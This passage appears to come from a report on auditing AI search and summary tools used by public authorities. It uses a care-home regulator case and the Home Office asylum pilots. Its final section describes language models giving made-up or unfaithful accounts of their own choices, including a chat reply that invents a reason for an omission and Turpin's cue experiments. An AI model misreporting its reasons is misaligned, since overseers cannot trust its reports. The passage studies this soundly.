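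In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The short history and heavy use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

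Removal tests have the opposite weakness, as Shanklin and colleagues also point out. When either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. For example, if a scorer takes one point off any page that is handwritten or badly scanned, and a letter is both, testing one property at a time would suggest that neither made any difference. A regulator who has only single-removal results should therefore ask for some tests that change two properties at once.

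### Edits that would have brought the item in

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For the points system, one such change is typing the letter. *CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that searches by trial and error for such changes to the input of a neural document ranker. The user picks a document near the top of the results, and the tool deletes larger and larger sets of sentences until the document drops out of the top results. In the demonstration, a search for "covid outbreak" ranks a false story about microchips in vaccines third. Deleting the two sentences that contain the search words moves it to eleventh.

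That explains why the system showed a document, but two other features of CREDENCE could help explain why it excluded a letter. The tool can add words from a document to the query until the document rises. Adding "5G" lifts the false story to second place, and adding "5G microchip" lifts it to first. For the nurse's letter, a similar search might show that adding "tablets" to the query would have been enough to include it, and the regulator could then run the better query. The tool also lets users edit a document and rank it again, so a clerk could type out the nurse's letter and put it through the system. If the typed copy lands well inside the first 1,000, the text recognition caused the exclusion. This takes ten minutes and uses the real ranker rather than an imitation of it.

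In *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, Chandna and Sen (2024) try to explain why a document missed the top results by finding words that would raise its rank if added. They first train a small classifier to imitate how the ranker separates the top documents from the rest for one query. They then search for a small set of extra words that changes the classifier's answer, add those words to the document, and run the real ranker to see whether the document rises. They tested this on 500 query-document pairs from each of three collections, using six rankers. The document rose in 46 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the ranker, the collection and the type of classifier.

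These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Chandna and Sen counted any rise as a success, so a document that moved from 400th place to 399th would count even though nobody would see it. The average edit added between 8 and 19 words, which is long for an explanation. On one collection, a cruder method that copied words from the top five results into the document did as well for two of the neural rankers.

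The method can only add words, so it can't identify handwriting or a bad scan as the problem. But if it recommends adding "medication" to a letter that visibly contains the word three times, the regulator can infer that the software misread the page.

A counterfactual explanation also holds only for the item it describes. The nurse's letter would have been included if it had been typed, but a typed letter that had no letterhead, named the incident and fell outside the dates would score 2 and stay excluded. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can always supply a set of new values that would change the outcome whatever the item's other properties were. They find that nearly all existing tools show only that a change would have worked for this item with everything else held constant. That is enough for a care-home owner who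 asks about one letter, but an authority that wants to know how its system treats handwriting in general has to try the same change on many letters.

### Comparing the item with those ranked above it

Since the care-home system has a fixed number of places, the regulator may want to know why a particular medication chart ranked above the letter. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) automate this sort of comparison for recommender systems, which suggest films or music based on what a user has liked. Their software looks for items in the user's profile whose removal would reverse the order of two recommendations. In their example, the system ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart* because an invented user liked *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*.

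The best all-round method tested by Varasteh and colleagues found a reversal for 77 to 92 per cent of users, compared with 32 to 63 per cent for a method based on Shapley values. The comparison probably put the Shapley method at a slight disadvantage, because it had to work with ten clusters of items instead of single items. The better method's reversals took between 7 and 24 deletions on average, and a list of 24 films is too long to explain much. For some pairs, no realistic deletion will reverse the order. They have not yet tested whether people find these explanations useful.

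For an evidence file, the query corresponds to the user's profile. An analyst could delete words from "residents not given medication, no nurse on duty at night" to see which deletions move the letter above the chart. If deleting "medication" is enough, the chart ranked higher because it shared that word with the query, which does little to show whether it was the better evidence.

The regulator can't make this comparison for all 1,014 documents ranked above the letter. In the credit case, Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing a refused applicant with someone close to the pass mark, partly because an example in the official interpretation does the same. By the same reasoning, she should start with the documents ranked around 1,000th, which the letter would have had to outrank. Comparing the letter with the top-ranked chart would show many differences that didn't affect the result.

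Looking at the whole list can reveal a bias that explanations of single scores miss. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) demonstrates this with an invented hiring model that multiplies the score of anyone from one university by 0.7. Its method measures how each feature affects the order of the list. When the researchers added a strong candidate from that university, only this method gave the university more importance than it had in an ordinary list. The explanation of individual scores also listed meeting the job requirements as the most important feature even when every candidate met them, so that the requirements could not have affected the order. The same researchers designed the method and the test, and the model had only five features. But the example is close to the regulator's problem, because a seemingly neutral fact about a person is the reason for their low place.

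Explanations of a whole list get worse as the list grows. Chowdhury and colleagues test an explanation by rebuilding the ranking from it and comparing the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. For a ranker based on the language model BERT, their method scored 0.59 on ten documents, 0.45 on twenty and 0.39 on a hundred. At 0.39, the rebuilt ranking puts about 70 per cent of pairs in the same order as the original, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The regulator's list is ten times as long as the longest they tested.

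They also asked thirty people to put five short passages in order using bar charts of the attributions. Participants who saw charts from the new method reached a tau of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for those who saw random charts, so people can get information from such charts when the list is very short.

Chowdhury and colleagues say that existing attributions for rankings often contradict one another. They propose conditions that any sound attribution should meet and prove that only their method meets them all. Heuss and colleagues claim the same mathematical foundation for their method, but Chowdhury and colleagues deny that it qualifies. Much of the dispute seems to be about what to divide among the features. One method divides the change in the order of the list, while the other divides the change in how well the list serves the user. For a single letter, the change in that letter's position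 is more useful, and Heuss and colleagues suggest it as another option for their method.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how logical and coherent it seems to its audience. Researchers sometimes measure only plausibility. In *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025), five people rated the clarity and persuasiveness of a language model's reasons for its film rankings. Extra training raised the average rating from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5, which the study counts as better explainability. But the ratings can't show whether the model ranked the films for those reasons. For record matching, *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that explanations computed from outside the models were more faithful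 than the models' own.

Tests of faithfulness mostly work by changing the input and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Two common tests apply to an explanation that picks out a set of features $R$ as the reason for a score $s(x)$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the real reason should lower the score a lot. It should also have a low sufficiency figure, because the score should fall only a little when the real reason is all that is kept.

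Shanklin and colleagues prove that criteria like these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a scorer gives a document 2 points for naming the incident, falling within the dates, or both, and 1 more point for having a letterhead. A document with all three properties scores 3. One explanation attributes this score to naming the incident, and another attributes it to the letterhead.

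| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| It names the incident | 0 | 1 |
| It is on letterhead | 1 | 2 |

Without the incident, the document still gets its 2 points for the dates, so comprehensiveness favours the letterhead explanation. But a document that names only the incident scores 2 and one that has only the letterhead scores 1, so sufficiency favours the incident explanation.

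Even within one criterion, the verdict can change with the choice of trials. Explanation infidelity is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how the score will change. In the earlier example with a bonus of 2, the removal values are 2 and 2 and the Shapley values are 1 and 1. If the tester removes one property at a time, the removal values predict each drop exactly and the Shapley values are wrong by 1 each time. If the tester adds a trial that removes both properties, the removal values predict a drop of 4 when the true drop is 2, while the Shapley values predict it exactly. Over the three trials, the average squared error is $4/3$ for the removal values and $2/3$ for the Shapley values, so the Shapley values now look more faithful.

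Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until the purpose of the explanation is specified, and they reject the idea that one of the criteria must be the correct one. This seems right, and it means the regulator can insist that a supplier who advertises faithful explanations say which changes it tested, what it compared the document with, and what result would have counted as a failure. For her purpose, the most useful test is whether changing the stated reason in the real system gets the letter included.

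*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs. When a system is built on such a model, a tester who removes a sentence and sees the score fall must therefore run both versions several times to check that the fall was not just variation between runs.

### A study of money-laundering alerts

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system with such tests built in. Banks' monitoring software produces many alerts about possible money laundering, and staff must quickly dismiss, watch or escalate each one. In the study, a language model recommends one of these outcomes. The software first retrieves evidence, such as transactions, customer details and policy documents, and labels each item. The model must cite these labels in its reasons and list contradicting or missing evidence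 separately. A checking program rejects invented citations and figures that don't match the evidence.

The full system then tests the model's reasons with two kinds of change. First, the model proposes small, realistic edits to the facts that should change the outcome, such as removing a link to a high-risk counterparty. A separate validator, which may be a set of rules or a simple scoring model, checks whether each edit would change the outcome or the risk score enough to count. Second, the software removes a piece of evidence that the model cited as important and runs the model again. A faithful model should stop citing the missing item and adjust its reasons or its recommendation.

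The researchers compared the full system with a version that retrieved evidence but skipped these checks. The flip rate is the share of alerts for which the system found a valid outcome-changing edit within a set limit. It was 0.41 without the checks and 0.58 with them, while the evidence-removal score rose from 0.57 to 0.76. A model without retrieval had a flip rate of 0.28 and an evidence-removal score of 0.39.

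The improvement is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The full system keeps only counterfactuals that pass its checks, so it should do better on measures similar to those checks. The flip rate also depends on the validator's verdict, and an edit that changes that verdict may not reflect what influenced the language model. Torres and colleagues used synthetic data, did not name their language models and gave no confidence intervals. Their paper refers to a section on the counterfactual protocol that it doesn't contain, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the test. Even if the results are accurate, 42 per cent of alerts had no valid flip.

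The study also examines a different stage from retrieval, where the nurse's letter was lost. Its checks test how the model responds when evidence is removed from the bundle, so they can't reveal that retrieval left something out. An official could receive a recommendation that passed every check but rested on an incomplete file. To cover retrieval, the authority would also have to add excluded items to the bundle and see whether the recommendation changed.

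### The case for using only interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can interpret. She pointed out that an explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person relying on it can't tell which cases those are. Explanations may also leave out too much. In her example, a heat map of the parts of a dog photograph that a classifier used as evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the heat map for "transverse flute".

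Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret risk score in the *Loomis* case. She suggested banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative was to require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable ones are. This would suit public authorities well, because the supplier would have to compare the models before any case arises.

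The main objection is that Rudin made her claim about accuracy most strongly for data in meaningful columns, such as age or number of convictions, and free text such as a letter has no such columns. A points system needs somebody to anticipate that "I gave all of them their tablets at ten" is about medication, along with all the other ways of saying it. The keyword searches in the 1985 study show how much a method can miss even when anyone can read it.

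Evidence on the size of this loss is mixed. In the money-laundering study, simple rules scored 0.29 for escalation on F1, which combines precision and recall, while the full system scored 0.62. But two ordinary machine-learning models closed most of that gap, scoring 0.51 and 0.56, and the language model without retrieval scored only 0.41. The rules also caught slightly more of the suspicious alerts than the full system, with recall of 0.78 against 0.75. Their weakness was low precision, as only 18 per cent of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. For an official worried about missing evidence, false alarms are a smaller problem than lost letters. However, Torres and colleagues used a deliberately minimal set of rules, and most of their data were transaction records, so the study can't show how large the loss would be for letters.

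Work on document search gives some support to both sides. Chowdhury and colleagues mention readable ranking models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Engineers can reduce these models to short formulas with very little loss of accuracy, but somebody still has to define the features. In 2021, researchers compared search methods on BEIR, a collection of 18 sets of search tasks. BM25, a word-counting formula related to TF-IDF, beat several embedding models on subjects outside their training data, but slower neural models that rescore the top results did better on average. Embedding models have improved since then. An authority can't assume that the opaque method works better on its own files, but it can test this fairly easily by running both methods on an old case and sampling what each leaves out.

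Rudin's objection is strong against surrogates and attributions, which approximate the ranker and may be wrong about the one letter that matters. It is weaker against an edit that somebody has tested in the real system. If the typed copy of the nurse's letter comes 400th and the scanned original comes 1,015th, the regulator has learned that typing it raised its rank, even though she still can't read the embeddings. This explanation is incomplete, because other changes might also have raised the letter's rank.

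An authority can also combine the two kinds of model by keeping the opaque ranker to find documents and adding a few readable rules that only bring more documents in, such as a rule that every handwritten item goes to a person. Such rules can't lower recall because they don't remove any of the documents shown. In the care-home file, the handwriting rule would add the 120 handwritten items that Marsh read.

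## Checking what a summary omits or changes

A rule that sent every handwritten item to a person would have put the nurse's letter in front of the regulator, but it would not have helped with the care assistant's email. The system had already shown the regulator that email, ranked 640th, but she worked from the four-page summary, which omits the withdrawal.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the care assistant said in her statement that she worked four of the eleven nights and heard about the other seven from colleagues. A summary of her evidence could go wrong in four ways.

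| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented content | "Two residents went to hospital", which no document mentions |
| Distorted content | "She saw for herself that there was no nurse on any of the eleven nights" |
| Omission | The summary reports the statement but not the withdrawal |
| Shifted emphasis | The summary gives the statement a page and the withdrawal half a sentence |

A reader can catch the first two by picking a sentence and looking for its source, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. The regulator would have received the same four pages if the care assistant had never withdrawn anything, so she can't tell from them whether anything was withdrawn. A gap isn't suspicious in itself, because a summary this short has to leave out a lot. Shifted emphasis is partly visible in the summary, since she can see how much space each point gets, but she needs the documents to judge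 whether it deserves that space.

Checking a summary's sentences measures something like precision, the share of its content that is right. To measure how much the summary omits, which is a question of recall, a checker needs facts from outside it, just as measuring recall earlier required a sample from outside the shown set.

### The Home Office pilots

Between May and December 2024, Britain's Home Office tested two AI tools on asylum cases, and it published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on applicants' home countries.

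| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, then September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |

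The Home Office ran each pilot in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. Officials logged their own cases. The 23-minute saving was 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that officials without the tool took about 72 minutes. Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and about 25 while officials were writing the decision.

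Technical specialists checked every interview summary before an official could use it. They removed the 9 per cent they found inaccurate or incomplete, and officials decided those cases in the usual way. The remaining summaries had no source references, and some officials said that using them saved little time as a result. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* places the complaint about missing references in the policy-search pilot, but the Home Office recorded it as being about the interview summaries. Users of policy search said they got enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries.

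The results of the survey on interview summaries come from only 26 officials, all in the first phase. Another 34 officials in that phase did not reply, and the Home Office discarded the six responses from the second. The 23 per cent who were not fully confident in the summaries would therefore be six of the 26. Twenty of the officials who replied in the first phase said the summary helped them to understand a case quickly, but only eleven thought it gave the right amount of information.

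### What the finding on decision quality supports

The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse. Reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the department's system for recording the quality of casework. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and never gave the interview summary as a reason for not upholding a decision.

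This gives some support to the narrow claim that officials seem to decide about as well as their colleagues when they receive a summary that a specialist has already passed and are still supposed to go through the usual stages. It can't support a claim about unchecked summaries, because the specialists had removed the ones most likely to mislead. If one faulty summary in five led to a bad decision, the tool would cause bad decisions in $0.09 \times 0.2$, or 1.8 per cent, of all cases in ordinary use, and the pilot would have recorded none of them.

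The pilot was also too small to detect a moderate effect. The Home Office did not publish the size of the dip-sample. Even if reviewers had assessed all 429 logged cases in the interview pilot and found about half the decisions satisfactory, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points. A fall in the share of satisfactory decisions from 50 to 42 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

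*An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the borders inspectorate, reports that about half of the decisions in Calibre's routine samples were satisfactory in the year to March 2025. The inspectors also found reasons to doubt the scores. For the 12 months to October 2025, they calculated that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62 per cent, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check how well the technical specialists assess decisions, but only 28 per cent of those checks produced a satisfactory score in the year that included the pilots. Errors in scoring tend to make two groups look more alike than they are. The pilot also relied on technical specialists to screen the summaries, so some faulty ones may have got through.

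None of the officials interviewed about the summaries thought the summaries had influenced a decision or could. But an official who never learned that her summary had left something out could not have reported the omission.

### After the rollout

Every asylum decision-making unit had policy search by July 2025, but the interview tool did not go into operation until 27 April 2026. A week earlier, the minister Alex Norris (2026) had answered an MP who asked what the Home Office knew about the tools' error rates. The written answer to Parliament, *Asylum*, gave only the 9 and 23 per cent figures from the pilot. In a second answer, also headed *Asylum* (2026), Norris said that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim.

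Home Office experts then checked 203 of the summaries that the tool produced between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 per cent failed a first assessment, and that 30 of the 56 given a second assessment failed it. The campaigners put the second failure rate at 15 per cent by dividing 30 by 203, which counts the 147 summaries that had no second assessment as passes. The failure rate among the 56 was 54 per cent, but that figure applies to the other 147 only if the experts picked the 56 at random. If the 30 that failed the second assessment had all passed the first, about 75 of the 203 summaries (37 per cent) failed at least one assessment. If all 30 had also failed the first, the total is about 45 (22 per cent).

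Either figure is well above the pilot's 9 per cent, but the comparison is unreliable because nobody outside the department knows what counted as a failure. A stricter standard could produce the same rise. The Home Office could settle this by publishing the criteria.

Open Rights Group objects that the experts checked only about 0.3 per cent of the summaries. That small share has little effect on the precision of the estimate, which depends almost entirely on the size of the random sample. With 203 summaries, an estimated failure rate of 22 per cent is accurate to within about six points, whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000. The objection is much stronger on behalf of individual applicants. In the pilot, a specialist read every summary and removed the bad ones. In ordinary use, checking 203 summaries does not help applicants whose summaries go unchecked. At a failure rate of 22 per cent,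 about 15,000 of the estimated 70,000 summaries would be faulty.

The evidence on policy search is thinner. The inspectors found that its effectiveness and reliability varied. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that experts were still testing it, but by August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office has committed to publishing updated evaluations, and the inspectorate has asked the campaigners for information while it draws up next year's topics.

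### Errors that affect some groups more than others

An average failure rate can also hide whose facts are omitted. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. He had four models summarise both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both new in 2024, and two models from 2019 that served as benchmarks. Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* puts the total at 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 per person. With so many pairs, chance can't easily explain a consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries.

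Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. It more often left out similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives the example of an 84-year-old man whose summary said he had a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes for a woman called her "independent" despite her limitations. Llama 3 used gender-neutral language.

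A social worker who saw only the woman's summary would have had no reason to suspect an omission. Comparing it with the man's reveals the omission and shows that gender made a difference, without anyone having to decide which summary is better. Rickman points out that even the tone of an accurate summary may affect what practitioners decide, although he measured the summaries, not the care people later received.

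Google has since replaced that version of Gemma, so the study is poor evidence about current models. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, Rickman stresses that new models keep arriving and that all of them need testing. His method is easy to reuse, but it cannot detect a detail, such as a woman's fall, that a model leaves out of both versions. Another limit is that gender or nationality can properly affect an asylum claim, so a swapped transcript may describe a different case.

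The Department for Transport has a related problem with its Consultation Analysis Tool, which finds themes in public consultation responses and assigns each response to them. The department built the tool with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Staff review the list of themes. Several language models then classify each response, and the tool assigns it to a theme only if a majority agree. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that the institute found the tool systematically less accurate for certain demographic groups, but it doesn't name the groups or give the size of the gap.

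The safeguards that Computer Weekly lists don't fully address this. The department keeps demographic details out of the prompts, but the institute's researchers warn that a model may do worse on poor English or slang, and both of those remain in the responses. The staff review makes it very likely that every main theme gets onto the list, but it takes place before the models assign anything. Voting helps only if the models make their mistakes on different responses. If three models each misread 10 per cent of responses, independently of one another, at least two of them will misread

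$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

If all three have trouble with the same slang, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Staff may catch some of these errors when they return to the results to write the report and choose quotations. A minister who reads only how many people raised each point will not see these errors.

### Listing the facts before reading the summary

To find an omission, a checker needs to know what the summary should contain before she reads it. She reads the source documents, lists the material facts, and marks as essential any that a decision-maker could not properly ignore. Only then does she read the summary and mark which of those facts it reports correctly. If she read the summary first, she would tend to list the facts it included.

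To check the care assistant's evidence, the checker first searches all 1,000 documents in the shown set for her name. Starting from the documents the summary mentions would miss the withdrawal, which isn't one of them.

| Fact | Essential | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The care assistant said that no nurse was on duty on the eleven nights | Yes | Yes |
| She said that residents went without their medication | Yes | Yes |
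| She had worked at the home for three years | No | Yes |
| The January rota names no nurse for those nights | Yes | Yes |
| She later emailed to withdraw her statement | Yes | No |

Coverage is the share of the listed facts that the summary reports correctly:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

The missing fact undermines the first two, so the authority should also have a rule that a summary fails if it omits any essential fact, however high its coverage. Two people should draw up the list separately, since they are likely to disagree about what is material, just as document reviewers disagree about what is relevant. Partial credit can help when a summary shifts the emphasis. If the summary had reduced the withdrawal to "although she later expressed doubts", the checker might give it half a mark and note the wording.

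The checker has to do the reading that the summary was meant to save, so an authority can realistically check only a sample of cases, though the sample need not be small. In the pilot, going through an asylum transcript without the tool took about 72 minutes. If listing the facts doubled this, checking 200 cases would take 480 hours. Saving 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases would free nearly 27,000 hours, so the check would use less than 2 per cent of the time saved.

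The regulator can't learn from a sample whether her own summary is complete. She can do a smaller version of the check herself by searching for everything else sent in by each witness whose evidence she means to rely on. Searching for the care assistant's other submissions takes a few minutes and turns up the email.

### What source references can show

A source reference links a statement in a summary to the passage it rests on. If every statement has one, the regulator can catch invented and distorted content fairly quickly. For example, if the summary states that the care assistant saw all eleven nights herself, the link leads to a paragraph in which she says she worked on four of them. The supplier can automatically reject links to passages that don't exist, as the checking program in the money-laundering study did. A person still has to read each linked passage, because it may exist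 but not support the statement.

Source references can't reveal an omission, because they are attached only to what the summary includes. The sentence about the care assistant's statement would link correctly to the statement, dated 9 February and signed. The regulator could follow every link in the four pages, find them all correct, and still not know about the email. She did much the same when she opened forty documents and found the summary described them accurately. Good links may even make her overconfident, because a page with a reference after every sentence looks thorough.

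Links are more useful for finding omissions if the software also lists the documents that no statement cites. If the summary cites 40 of the 1,000 documents, that list will contain 960, far too many to read. But the software could narrow it to documents that come from a witness the summary relies on and are dated after the evidence it cites. The withdrawal email meets both conditions, and probably few other documents do.

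### Removing, moving and repeating

The coverage check shows that the withdrawal is missing from the summary, but not why. To find out, the authority can change the file and run the summary again. It first removes the care assistant's statement. If the paragraph about her evidence disappears, the model was using the statement. It then puts the statement back and removes the email. If summaries made with and without the email differ no more than repeated summaries of the same file do, the email had no influence on what the regulator read.

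The two suspected causes are the cutoff at about the 500th document and the prompt's request for evidence "for" each allegation. The authority can test both at once by moving the email to the top of the list, changing the prompt to request evidence for and against, and running each combination of email position and prompt ten times. The results might look like this.

| Position of the email | Prompt asks for evidence "for" | Prompt asks for evidence "for and against" |
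|---|---|---|
| 640th | Withdrawal appears in 0 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |
| First | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the email is in 640th place, the better prompt makes no difference because the model never receives the email. When the email is moved to the top, the model receives it but usually leaves it out of the summary under the old prompt. An authority that tried each remedy separately might have given up on the prompt and wrongly concluded that position was the whole problem.

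Where a passage appears in a file can affect how accurately a model summarises it, even when the whole file fits into the model. David Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that language models summarised the beginning and end of long documents more faithfully than the middle. Models have changed a great deal since then, so an authority should test its own. It can insert a mock withdrawal near the start, middle or end of an old file and count how often the summary mentions it in each position.

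One run of each version is not enough. In the lower left cell of the table, a tester who ran the summary once would have had a 30 per cent chance of seeing the withdrawal and thinking the problem solved. Ten runs are better but still weak evidence by themselves, because a model that drops the fact one time in five could produce ten good runs in a row.

Agreement between runs isn't evidence of completeness either. All ten runs in the upper left cell agree, and all ten leave out the withdrawal.

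The authority also has to repeat the tests when anything changes. *Automating the hostile environment* points out that Microsoft, whose cloud service runs the asylum tools, regularly updates and replaces the models it offers. A summary tool's behaviour can therefore change even if nobody at the Home Office has changed the tool.

### An index as an alternative

An index lists every document with its date, author, type and length, and the official decides what to open. Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges may use Copilot to index the parties' evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED the department's tools are used only "to assist in navigating interview records and policy information", a description that would fit an index.

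Anyone can check an index for omissions by counting its entries, which is its great advantage over a summary. If the shown set holds 1,000 documents and the index has 998 entries, two are missing, and software can identify them. A summary has no total to check against. If the index is sorted by author and date, the care assistant's email comes directly below her statement. The regulator might see only "email to the authority, one page", but would have an obvious reason to open an email that a key witness sent soon after signing a statement.

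An index can also cover the excluded documents with little effort. The entry for the nurse's letter might read "handwritten, two pages, sender not identified", which the software can produce even if it misreads every word of the letter. The full index would have 10,000 entries, but the regulator could filter it by type to list the handwritten documents.

Reading an index of the 1,000 documents at five seconds an entry takes nearly an hour and a half, compared with a few minutes for four pages. Reading the documents themselves at five minutes each would take 83 hours. Labels can also mislead if a language model writes them, because each one is a short summary with the same four weaknesses. The label "staff correspondence", for example, would hide the withdrawal about as well as leaving it out. Taking the date, sender and subject line directly from each document is safer.

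An index of documents is also little help with one long document. An asylum interview is a single transcript, and an applicant may mention an arrest in answer to question 20 and correct the date at question 95. The index would have to list topics and every question where each comes up. A model has to decide what belongs under each topic, so it can miss the correction, and counting entries won't reveal the omission. A word search for the place or the month catches some of these misses. An official who has to decide whether the applicant contradicted himself should still read the whole transcript, because both the index and the search may miss a correction made in different words.

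For the care-home file, the regulator would do best with both the summary and the index. She could use the summary to learn what the case is about and which witnesses matter, and the index to see what else those witnesses sent. If she compared the four-page summary with the index entries for the care assistant, she could notice within a minute that the summary cites only one of the assistant's two documents.

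## Whether a language model's account of its own selection is accurate

The index shows the regulator that the care assistant's withdrawal email exists, and she may want to know why the summary left it out. When she asks in the system's chat window, it replies that the email was a brief follow-up that did not change the substance of the evidence. This explanation can't be right, because the email ranked too low to reach the model that wrote the summary.

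### An answer composed afterwards

A language model generates text one token at a time, computing from the preceding text which token is likely to come next. When the regulator asks about the email, the preceding text consists of her question, the conversation so far and any documents the software adds. The model continues that text with the kind of sentence that usually follows such a question. Its answer isn't based on a record of how the system made its selection, because the system doesn't give the model one.

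How far the reply could reflect the real selection depends on the set-up. In the care-home system, an embedding model ranked the documents, so the chat model is describing another program's work. If a single language model had instead graded the documents and answered the question in separate sessions, the second session would have started with the grades at most, without the calculations behind them. Within one session, a model reuses stored results from earlier text, so its reply could in principle draw on the calculations that produced the grades, although this is not guaranteed.

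A model can also explain a choice that it never made. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave a model the correct answers to questions it had got wrong and had it write a step-by-step explanation of each. They wanted the explanations as worked examples for later prompts and were not testing honesty. The regulator could try something similar by telling the chat model that the summary had included the email and asking why. If the model gives an equally good reason for the opposite result, its first reason is little evidence of why the email was left out.

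*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations separately for plausibility and faithfulness. In its opening example, the small model Gemma 7b's explanation of an answer about giving elderly donors' kidneys to young patients scored 0.87 for plausibility but only 0.47 for faithfulness. The faithfulness score is only approximate, since Dhaini and colleagues found that different measures of faithfulness can give substantially different results for the same explanations.

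### Reasoning written before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning deserves more weight than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it as input when generating the answer, so it can affect the result. But it can also omit something that influenced the answer and include steps that made no difference.

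In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured which steps in a model's maths solutions matter. They stopped the model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step matters if adding it changes that count a lot. In one solution, two passages that check for a mistake read almost alike, but only the second, which uncovered a sign error, changed the chance of reaching the original answer, raising it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

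Du and colleagues then gave other language models only the text and asked which steps mattered. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by the measurements. Special training helped considerably on solutions with a wrong final answer, but much less on those with a correct one. The researchers did not test people, but an official who skims a page of reasoning for the sentence that determined the result faces the same task.

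Sometimes there may be no such sentence. With its reasoning mode on, 61 per cent of the smallest model's responses were, at every step, more likely than not to end in the correct answer, compared with 24 per cent with the mode off. Du and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before its response began. That seems too strong, because each of the 50 continuations included fresh reasoning, which may have produced the correct answer. Still, it seems that in many responses no single step turned a likely failure into a likely success. On the hardest problems, nearly every response contained at least one step that mattered. The models were small and the tasks mathematical, so the proportions may be quite different for a model grading letters.

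### Planting a cue

Researchers can test a model's account without understanding its internal workings. They ask a question, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. In most of those cases the cue made the difference, so an accurate account should mention it. The disclosure rate is

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose account mentions the cue}}{\text{all answers that changed to match the cue}}$$

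Miles Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in 2023. In one version, every worked example in the prompt had (A) as its correct answer. The models of the time were then more likely to answer (A) to the new question, and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern.

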